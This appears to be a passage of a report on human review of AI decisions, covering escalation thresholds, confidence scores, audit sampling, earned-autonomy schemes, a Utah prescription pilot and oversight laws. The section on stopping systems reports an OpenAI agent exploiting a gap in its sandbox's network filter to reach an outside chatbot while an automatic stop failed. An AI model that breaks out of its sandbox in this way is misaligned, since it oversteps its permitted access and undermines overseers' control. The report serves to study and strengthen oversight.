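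### When the queue grows or the AI system gets worse

The methods described so far assume that the AI system's error rate for a given score stays the same. But it can change, for example when fraudsters adopt new tactics or a hospital buys a different scanner. Engineers call this drift. It makes review harder because the organisation needs more of its reviewers' time when the AI system makes more mistakes.

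Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, modelled a system that can adjust its threshold from one moment to the next. It escalates a decision if

expected cost of leaving it to the AI ≥ cost of the review + cost of the delay to other cases

As in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a decision must be riskier to go to a person when the queue is longer. During drift, the expected harm from errors rises for every decision. Less risky decisions then go to a person too, but only if the extra harm outweighs the extra congestion expected from a period of drift.

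In the simulation, leaving a task with risk score s to the AI system carries a penalty of 50 × s² in normal times and 100 × s² during drift, and a review carries a penalty of 2. If delay is ignored, the system should escalate every task with a score above 0.20, or above 0.14 during drift. If adding a task to the queue also carries a delay penalty of 6, the thresholds double to 0.40 and 0.28.

The simulated platform received ten tasks a minute, and its five reviewers could each handle 1.2. The adjustable threshold had an average cost of 26.05, compared with 58.37 for a fixed threshold and 27.00 for a rule that accounted for the queue but not for drift. Most of the reduction therefore came from accounting for the queue. Detecting drift lowered the cost by less than 4 percent, although it cut the rate of severe errors from 4.65 to 2.54 percent. The comparison with the fixed threshold probably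 overstates the adjustable threshold's advantage, because the fixed threshold left the reviewers almost idle, with an average of 0.22 tasks in the queue or under review. A lower fixed threshold would have used their time better.

The model also shows that adjusting the threshold can't help when people must review more claims, on average, than the team can handle. Suppose the insurer decides that people must see every claim above a certain risk. That means 500 claims on a normal day and 1,500 on the one day in five with drift. The average is 700 a day, exactly the team's limit. If the average were any higher, either the backlog would grow without limit or some claims that the insurer considers too risky to automate would go unreviewed. More reviewers or fewer claims would solve the problem.

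Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never make mistakes and that the system always correctly detects whether drift is under way. If the insurer discovers drift only through customer complaints, its threshold stays too high until the complaints arrive.

### Errors made with high confidence

Every method that ranks decisions by the AI system's confidence fails to send reviewers the errors that the system is confident about. Giving reviewers more time or better training cannot change that. Even with the insurer's helpful risk score, four of the ten daily errors are outside the 600 claims that the team reviews.

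Researchers often measure how well confidence predicts errors by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 16 systems in Chatrath and colleagues' study scored between 0.56 and 0.71. Their accuracy figures imply that each system made 30 to 44 percent of its errors in the half of cases where it was most confident.

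The insurer in the example needs a much better score than that. The table shows how many errors the team would find among 600 claims at different values, with a catch rate of 50 percent. It assumes that the scores of right and wrong decisions follow two bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC of the risk score | Wrong claims among the 600 reviewed | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
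| 0.65 (about the median of the 16 systems) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.71 (the best of the 16) | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 3 |

Selecting claims for review by the median system's confidence would still catch more than twice as many errors as selecting them at random. But more than eight of the ten wrong claims would go through without review. An insurer might do better with a score trained on its own past errors, since the 16 systems only reported how confident they were.

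Some models' confidence contains no useful information about whether their answers are right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on users' own devices and found that its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 percent and almost never varied. That confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance, and similar small models scored between 0.47 and 0.52. A threshold based on this confidence would select claims more or less at random.

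A model's confidence can also be well calibrated without helping anyone choose what to review. In a well-calibrated model, for example, answers with a stated confidence of 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its right and wrong answers get the same score. If the insurer's system attached a confidence of 99.9 percent to every claim, the figure would be accurate, but nobody could use it to find the ten wrong ones.

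Calibration matters when the stakes differ, because p × K × d requires an actual probability. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a fairly small model that predicts future events. Predictions made with 93 percent confidence came true 70 percent of the time, and those made with 75 percent confidence came true 44 percent of the time. An insurer that relied on such figures would underestimate the risk and review too few expensive claims. A probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity, gave much more accurate probabilities. But it ranked the predictions no better than the stated confidence did (AUROC was about 0.76 for both). If every error cost the same, switching to the probe would hardly change which claims the insurer reviewed.

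A more capable model does not necessarily have better confidence estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models did better than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated form of random guessing. Larger models and those that reasoned for longer were generally better calibrated, but newer models were not always better than their predecessors. In Chatrath and colleagues' study, accuracy and the AUROC were almost unrelated across the 16 systems. An organisation therefore has to test the confidence signal on its own cases, and test it again whenever it changes the model.

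A risk score can be based on something other than the model's confidence, such as whether its conclusions match the evidence. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate checker that compared the agents' conclusions with the evidence might have escalated many of these runs, however confident the agents were. But an AI model did the annotation, and the study covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many false alarms such a checker would raise on successful runs. Those false alarms would also use up reviewers' time.

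Reviewers' findings are a poor guide to how many confident errors get through. If the insurer updates its risk score using only the mistakes that reviewers find, the updates will reflect the kinds of claims the score already escalates. Fixed tiers send some confident errors to a person because they select claims by what is at stake. To find the others, the insurer needs people to check a random sample of the claims it would otherwise accept.

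## How often should the remaining decisions be checked?

The insurer's risk score sends 600 claims a day to reviewers. The insurer can check a random sample of the other 9,400 to estimate how many errors the score misses.

These checks can wait, so the team can do them in the one-seventh of its working day that it keeps free for sudden rushes. That is 600 minutes, enough for 100 checks of six minutes each.

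### What a random sample can show

If a share p of decisions is wrong, the probability that n random checks include at least one wrong decision is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the probability that all n are correct. Suppose the insurer draws its 100 daily checks from all 10,000 claims, of which one in 1,000 is wrong. On any one day, the sample has a 9.5 percent chance of including an error. A 95 percent chance takes about 2,994 checks, or 30 days, and by then the AI system has made about 300 errors.

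That assumes reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only half, the wait doubles to 60 days and the number of errors to 600. The wait also grows if the insurer samples only the 9,400 claims that its risk score does not flag. Those claims contain only four errors a day, so the insurer needs about 7,040 checks, or 70 days, for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

Many decisions can be wrong even when a sample of them contains no errors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, quotes the "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If n checks find no errors, one can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is at most about 3/n. (The 3 comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p, the error rate.) If one day's 100 checks find no errors, the insurer can rule out only error rates above 3 percent, or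 300 wrong claims a day. After 3,000 checks with no errors, the limit is 0.1 percent, which still allows ten wrong claims a day.

If reviewers miss some errors, the limit becomes 3/(n × d), where d is the share of errors they catch. The insurer has to measure d separately, for example by placing known mistakes (seeded errors) among real cases.

The estimate remains rough even when the checks find errors. Finding three errors in 3,000 checks gives an estimate of ten wrong claims a day, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 29.

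Precision depends mostly on the number of decisions checked, much less on the percentage. A fixed percentage, such as the 10 percent of normal cervical smears that US laboratories must re-check, therefore gives a large organisation a much more precise result than a small one. An office that makes 200 decisions a day and checks 10 percent of them would need 150 days for a 95 percent chance of catching an error that occurs once in 1,000 decisions. At the insurer, 10 percent would be 1,000 checks a day, more than the whole team can do.

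### Checking large claims more often

A simple random sample contains few of the decisions that matter most. If 500 of the 10,000 claims are large, 100 random checks a day include about five of them. If one in 1,000 large claims is decided wrongly, the insurer would need about 20 months to have a 95 percent chance of seeing such an error. Checking 50 large and 50 small claims a day instead would cut that to 60 days, but the wait for an error among the small claims would rise from 32 days to 60.

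To estimate the overall error rate from this sample, the insurer has to weight each error by the inverse of its claim's chance of selection. Reviewers check one large claim in 10 and one small claim in 190, so an error in a large claim counts as 10 errors and an error in a small claim counts as 190. Every claim needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't account for errors in a group that nobody samples.

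Counting errors without regard to their size can understate or overstate the harm they do. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) simulated random audits on historical transaction records. Among automatically approved card transactions, fraud's share of the money was about three times its share of the transactions. Among blockchain transfers, fraud's share of the money was only about 4 percent of its share of the transactions.

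Newer methods adjust each item's chance of being audited as results come in. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), several language models first judge each item. The method starts with the same audit probability for every item, then varies it while aiming for a target audit rate, and uses weights to correct for the uneven selection. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) introduces ATLAS, which directs experts to the corrections that would most change a final score. In the paper's experiments, ATLAS usually reached the desired precision with fewer audits than comparable methods, but it gains little when the items are very similar. It also assumes the experts' answers are correct.

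Both methods give limits that stay valid no matter when the organisation stops checking. The rule of three is valid only if the organisation chose the sample size n in advance, so a manager who checks the results daily and stops when they look good will claim more certainty than the sample supports.

AI models could also do some of the checking, which would allow a larger sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared language models with a trained but non-expert human reviewer, using experts' decisions as the standard. In both policy areas tested, a majority vote of three models came within two points of the human's F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms. Where errors are as rare as the insurer's, false alarms would probably outnumber real errors, as they do with hurried reviewers, so people would have to confirm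 what the models flagged.

### Going back to full checks after an error

A fixed sample stays the same size when the AI system gets worse. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for factory production lines in which the results determine how much inspectors check. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets out the steps:

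1. Check every item until i items in a row are free of defects.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items, chosen at random.
3. On finding a defect, return to checking every item until another i in a row are clean.

If errors occur independently at a constant rate p, full checking lasts an average of (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i) items. The sampling phase lasts 1/(fp) items on average, and inspectors check a fraction f of them. Dividing the checks in an average cycle by the items in it gives the average fraction checked:

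F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

The table uses f = 0.05 and i = 100 and assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch. If reviewers catch 50 percent of errors, the formula uses p × 0.5 instead of p, because only the errors they notice affect the plan.

| Error rate before review | Average share checked, all errors caught | Error rate after review | Average share checked, half of errors caught | Error rate after review |
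|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.09% | 5.2% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 13% | 0.87% | 8% | 0.96% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.5% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 40% | 4.0% |

With perfect reviewers, the average error rate after review never exceeds about 1.5 percent, however bad the system gets, because a worse system triggers more checking. Reviewers who miss half the errors not only let those errors through but also let the plan return to light sampling too soon. When the system's error rate is 5 percent, they leave eight times as many errors as perfect reviewers would.

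The plan also needs enough reviewers for the extra work. While 0.1 percent of claims are decided wrongly, the insurer would check about 550 claims a day on average. The team can check 700 a day, but the plan would require more than that once the error rate passed about 0.36 percent, and almost 9,000 at 5 percent. The insurer would then have to hold claims back or stop the AI system from deciding them. If it let the claims through unchecked, the 1.5 percent limit would no longer apply.

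### Switching rules

Inspection standards for goods that arrive in batches use a less abrupt version of the same idea. Inspectors check a sample from each batch, reject the batch if the sample contains too many defects, and make inspection stricter or looser according to recent results. ISO (1999), the international standards body, says in ISO 2859-1 that these switching rules protect the customer if quality deteriorates and can reward good quality with cheaper inspection. The standard also covers records and administrative procedures.

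SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* charts the version in an American military standard:

| Current inspection | What happens | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Inspectors reject 2 of 5 consecutive batches | Tightened inspection |
| Normal | 10 consecutive batches pass | Reduced inspection |
| Reduced | One batch fails | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | 5 consecutive batches pass | Normal inspection |
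| Tightened | 5 consecutive batches stay on tightened inspection | Stop inspecting under the plan |

The insurer could treat each day's claims as a batch and reject the batch if its 100 random checks find any error. At the usual error rate of one in 1,000, any five-day period would have about a 7 percent chance of triggering tightened inspection. If the rate rose to one in 100, the chance would be 94 percent, provided that reviewers caught every error in the sample. So although the insurer needs a month of these checks to find a single error at the usual rate, it would probably detect a tenfold increase within a week. But 500 wrong decisions would take effect in those five days, and the insurer would need to correct them.

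### Letting an AI system earn less review

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends relaxing approval requirements for AI agents that demonstrate reliability. Several proposals set specific rules for doing this. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, requires at least three, five or eight review cycles before each step up in autonomy, with an error rate below a threshold and no critical errors. One critical error immediately moves the system down a level, and any team member can demote it without approval. At the level where teams no longer review all output, those without past data start by reviewing a 20 percent sample.

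Several clean cycles are weak evidence unless each contains enough checks. Eight clean cycles of ten checks would rule out only error rates above about 4 percent. The same problem arises when each kind of task has its own record. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for running computer networks that demotes its agent only for the type of incident where failures have risen. This avoids penalizing the agent for types it handles well, but leaves fewer cases in each type's record.

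*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) bases an agent's promotion to greater autonomy partly on how often reviewers correct its work, but warns that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Automation bias can therefore lead to an agent's promotion, so a promotion rule also needs evidence of how carefully reviewers are checking.

Deng's method uses past random audits to calculate an upper limit for the error rate in each range of fraud scores. If the limit is low enough, the AI system may approve transactions in that range automatically, and people decide the rest. On one day of online payments, the method used 6,643 past audits with 85 errors, a rate of 1.3 percent. The upper limit was 1.9 percent, just below the permitted 2 percent, so the system approved 2,777 payments automatically. People decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones, so they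 reviewed 24 percent of that day's payments.

More audits don't always reduce the total amount of human review. In Deng's simulation, auditing 5 percent of the online payments led to people reviewing 27 percent in total, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Total review fell to 23 percent with 10 percent audits, then rose to 38 percent with 30 percent audits, because the audits took up reviewers' time. Deng simulated the audits by revealing the recorded answers, so no reviewer could miss a fraud. Real audits would probably need to be larger because reviewers can make mistakes.

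Utah is trying a staged reduction in physician review with real patients, using an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. They then review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says that this last phase can begin only if the system is "deemed safe" in the earlier ones. The agreement lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the AI system, but does not specify what results the system must achieve.

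By the rule of three, 250 reviews without an error would put the error rate below 1.2 percent, and 1,250 would put it below 0.24 percent. These limits apply to all of the about 190 medicines taken together, so the rate for any one medicine could be much higher. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the first threshold as 250 requests for each group of medicines, which would give much better evidence about each group.

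According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI system's recommendations to renew in the first five months. When the first physician asked for more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal 97 percent of the time. Because the second physician saw only disputed cases, this step could not lower the agreement rate. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report after about three months, Utah's AI office said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident.

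After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase. Nonalgorithmic reports 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, or about 257 a month. Reviewing a 10 percent sample would mean about 26 checks a month. If one decision in 100 were wrong, reviewers would need almost a year to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error. The state is nevertheless extending the approach to three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*).

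### When past checks stop being a guide

The rule of three and Dodge's formula assume that errors are independent and that their probability stays constant. In *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, Derman, Johns and Lieberman call a production process that meets both conditions "in statistical control". AI systems can easily violate these conditions. For example, a model that misreads one clause may be wrong about every claim that depends on it.

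An acceptable average error rate can hide a serious failure when errors are clustered. Suppose all ten of the insurer's daily errors fall among the 20 claims a day made under one unusual policy. Half of those customers get a wrong decision, yet the overall error rate is still one in 1,000. In a month of 3,000 random checks, reviewers would see only about six claims under that policy. Even if all six were correct, the error rate for the policy could be as high as 39 percent. Once someone finds a clustered error, though, the insurer can search for similar claims and correct them together.

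Errors can also cluster in time. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that Dodge's plan still limits the average error rate when the chance of error changes over time, but the limit can be much higher. In the worst case, a system makes 100 correct decisions while reviewers check everything, then gets every decision wrong as soon as they sample one in 20. On average, 19 wrong decisions pass before a check catches one, reviewers go back to checking everything, and the cycle repeats. About 16 percent of all decisions stay wrong, compared with the 1.5 percent limit when the chance of error is constant.

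Model updates raise a harder problem, since checks on the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. If the supplier updates the model every month, the insurer has to start again just after finishing its 3,000 checks. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for supervising coding agents, reruns test cases and automatically lowers an agent's autonomy if, for example, an upgrade makes its results worse. The insurer could do the same with old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. This is much faster than waiting for new errors, but it can't reveal mistakes on kinds of claims missing from the old set.

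Deng proves that past audits can't establish an AI system's current error rate without some assumption about how much it may have changed. If α is the highest acceptable error rate and ρ is the possible increase since the audits, the number of clean checks needed for 95 percent confidence is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − (α − ρ))

To confirm a limit of 0.1 percent, the insurer needs about 3,000 checks that find no errors if the error rate hasn't changed, and about 6,000 if the rate may have risen by 0.05 percentage points. If it may have risen by 0.1 points or more, no number of checks is enough. Checking for longer doesn't always help, because older results become less relevant. With 100 checks a day, the insurer could never confirm the limit if the error rate might rise by 0.1 points within about two months.

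The organisation has to choose this allowance itself. For online payments, Deng's method automated 84 percent of decisions when the allowance was zero, but only 5 percent when it let the error rate rise each day by a fortieth of the permitted limit. Setting the allowance too low is dangerous, however. In a stress test where it was half the true change, the method wrongly authorised automation in up to 61 percent of trials.

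Sampling is least useful against a single catastrophic error. To show that such errors occur less than once in a million decisions, the insurer would need about three million checks that found none, which would take 82 years at 100 a day. Even a check that found one would come after the harm. A person has to approve such decisions before they take effect, or the organisation has to keep them away from the AI system. Utah, for example, doesn't let Doctronic's system renew prescriptions for controlled substances in any phase, however good its record.

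## What authority must a reviewer have, and what does the law require?

Organisations give reviewers authority in five main forms, which differ most in what happens when the reviewer does nothing.

| Authority | If the reviewer does nothing | When it is usable |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | The action waits | Waiting does less harm than the errors that review prevents |
| Agreement of two people | The action waits | The stakes justify twice the reviewer time, and the two judge independently |
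| Veto within a time window | The action goes ahead when the window closes | A reviewer can reach the case before then |
| Stopping the system | The system keeps running | Someone notices the problem in time, and halting is itself safe |
| Reversal afterwards | The action stands | Someone finds the error, and the organisation can still undo the harm |

A long queue can make a veto worthless. Suppose the insurer lets each risky claim take effect after 30 minutes unless a reviewer objects. In the earlier queueing example, a lone reviewer at 90 percent utilisation took 54 minutes on average just to start on a claim. If that reviewer handles claims in order of arrival, about 61 percent of the reviews will finish after the window has closed. The window would have to last three hours to bring that down to 5 percent. (Both figures assume random arrivals and exponentially distributed review times.)

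Requiring two people to agree helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each independently catches half of the errors, a wrong decision gets past both a quarter of the time. If both trust the same misleading document, the second review adds nothing. Two six-minute checks per claim would also halve the number of claims the insurer's team could review, from 700 to 350 a day. In a random sample, the team would then catch 0.26 errors a day instead of 0.35. A second reviewer is therefore worth having only for a few grave decisions. Requiring agreement also blocks more correct decisions. If each person wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, the pair will block almost 10 percent.

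### How fast a person can stop a system

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central halt for research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, which describes the system behind the halt, a model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. Model output also stops if the Control Room system itself goes down.

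The 35 seconds start with the decision to intervene. Before that, a monitor has to detect the problem and a person has to decide what to do. In an incident two months earlier, the whole sequence took hours. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an OpenAI agent found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. The agent had been getting queries through for about 12 minutes when an alert fired, and it took an employee another three minutes to acknowledge the alert. An automatic stop should have ended the training run but didn't, so staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

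If the employee had decided to halt the agent as soon as they saw the alert, and the halt had taken 35 seconds, the agent would have been online for just under 16 minutes, nearly all of it before detection. At the invented insurer, a system that decides 10,000 claims a day around the clock gets through about four in 35 seconds, 108 in just under 16 minutes and more than 1,100 in the time that the September incident lasted. A faster halt therefore saves little time if detection is slow. Stopping the system also doesn't change the claims it has already decided.

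### Why irreversible actions need approval beforehand

Reversal is often the cheapest form of authority, because nobody has to wait for a reviewer. Its value depends on how much of the harm someone can undo. Let v be that share, and let p, K and d again be the probability of error, its cost and the catch rate. Approval beforehand prevents an expected loss of p × K × d. If the same reviewer looks at the case afterwards, reversal recovers only p × K × d × v. Approval beforehand is therefore the better choice when

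p × K × d × (1 − v) > cost of making the decision wait

If a €200 insurance claim has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being decided wrongly, reviewers catch half of the errors, and the insurer can repair 90 percent of the harm by paying later, then approval beforehand is worth one cent more than reversal afterwards. Almost any delay would outweigh that benefit. If the decision is instead to refuse an urgent operation, with the same chance of error and catch rate but harm that is valued at €100,000 and cannot be undone, approval beforehand is worth €50 more.

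The other forms of authority have the same weakness. The power to stop a system comes too late for a single quick action, such as deleting the only copy of a file. A veto can work only if a reviewer always responds in time, and a busy day can prevent that.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, such as when a patient needs an operation tonight but a rule holds every decision until morning. The insurer can avoid much of this problem by letting its system approve urgent treatment immediately and requiring an on-call reviewer's signature only for refusals. But a reviewer may still miss half of the wrong refusals, so some decisions may need two reviewers or no AI system at all.

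### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides the duty of human oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. This duty applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets public benefits.

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, a provider must build and supply the system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

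- understand its capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The article therefore requires two of the five forms of authority, stopping and reversal. It requires approval beforehand for only one kind of system. Oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context, but the article sets no review time, share of decisions to review or catch rate.

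Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. But the article leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources. A company could require a person to approve each decision or assign one person to monitor a thousand decisions, but it would have to defend its choice as proportionate.

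Whether human oversight works may be hard to judge from outside. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are still no clear standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. The duty concerning automation bias is also weak, because it is about awareness, which doesn't give a busy reviewer more time.

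The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. No deployer may act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act sets a number of reviewers only here. Recital 73, an explanatory passage that DATUREX GmbH reproduces on its data-protection site, makes the rule easier to meet. The two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries can be enough to record their checks. The Act also lets EU or national law waive the two-person rule, if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

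The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 26. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

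The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others. Companies therefore have no finished standard for adequate oversight. The regulation also softened a separate duty concerning staff in general. Employers must now take measures to help their staff understand AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough.

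Some systems will be exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system that reaches the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer that adopts a recruitment system in November 2027 and does not substantially modify it might never have to meet Article 14. The invented insurer would probably be outside these rules in any case, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not claims handling.

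### Decisions made solely by a machine

Most people in the EU who want a human to review an automated decision today rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

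Under this arrangement, a reviewer reverses a decision only when someone asks. People who don't know that a decision was wrong, or who give up, never get a review. If one in five wrongly refused customers complains, four in five wrong refusals will stand, even if the reviewer who handles complaints never makes a mistake.

The word "solely" also gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process for appearance's sake. To prevent this, guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require oversight to be more than a token gesture, and to be carried out by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had cut off several drivers over alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic.

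The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, so having a person at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take it outside Article 22. SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated a number and that the bank made the decision. On that view, Article 22 might have covered neither of them, because the agency would make no decision and the bank had a person in the process. The court did not define "strongly", and an organisation that wants to argue that its staff don't draw strongly on a score would need records of how often they depart from it.

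Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 did not amend the GDPR, but the European Commission separately proposed rewording the GDPR's Article 22 in November 2025. The new wording would make clear that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

The UK changed its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations may make significant decisions by machine alone in most cases, provided they tell people, let them respond and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". When assessing this, the organisation must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful"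 any more precisely, but ministers can specify by regulation what does and doesn't qualify.

### California's rules and the American directive on weapons

California's privacy agency has been more specific. Its rules on automated decision-making apply where technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. A business avoids them if a person is properly involved, which means someone who

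- knows how to interpret and use the system's output
- reviews and analyses that output together with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision

Otherwise, the business must tell people about the system and usually let them opt out. It can often replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

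The second condition indirectly affects how thorough a review must be. A reviewer with 25 seconds for a file would have trouble claiming to have analysed the output and the other relevant information. But the rules set no minimum, so a regulator would have to make that argument case by case.

A separate California law, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting an AI system deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, can make those decisions, and they must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers can still automate approvals. The state generally requires a decision within five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, but sets no minimum time for the physician's review.

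The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each target. An operator may supervise a weapon and intervene, or may activate it and let it select targets within set limits. The directive puts more emphasis on earlier checks. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against very fast attacks are exempt.

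Side by side, the rules differ widely in scope and agree in saying almost nothing about depth:

| Rule | Scope | Frequency and time | Authority | Left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems | Neither | Override, reverse, stop | How many decisions people see, staffing, time for each |
| AI Act, two-person rule | Biometric matches that someone acts on | Every such match; no minimum time | Both must confirm | How independently the two work |
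| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions made solely by machine | On request; a reply normally within a month | Change the decision | Who reviews, and how thoroughly |
| UK Act of 2025 | Much the same | On request; no minimum time | Human intervention | What "meaningful" involvement takes in practice |
| California privacy rules | Significant decisions in listed fields | Each decision, if the business wants to avoid the rules; no minimum time | Make or change the decision | Time for each decision |
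| California health insurance law | Denials, delays and changes on medical grounds | Every one; deadlines but no minimum time | Only a clinician can refuse | Caseload and time for each file |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | No review of each use of force | "Appropriate" judgment | Whether a person approves, supervises or only activates |

It is much easier to write a rule that gives reviewers authority than one that gives them enough time. A lawyer can check whether a job description includes the power to override a decision, but the time a proper review takes depends on the kind of case. But if a law sets how many decisions people must review and lets the organisation decide how long to spend on each, the organisation can comply by making every review shorter.

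### Can an oversight duty make things worse?

The legal scholar Ben Green believes that such duties can do too little good and can also cause harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some called for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that all three approaches assume people can reliably oversee algorithms, which most of the research contradicts.

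His second objection is that an oversight clause often makes a controversial system acceptable. Washington State, for instance, lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain circumstances if high-impact decisions receive meaningful human review. If the review doesn't work, the clause has helped the system get approved without making it safer. It also lets the vendor and the agency blame someone else when things go wrong, usually a junior official who had no say in buying the system.

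The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had described that last problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame in the same way, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators believed that a stuck-open valve was closed because a control-room light showed that the signal to close it had been sent. Much of the blame still fell on them.

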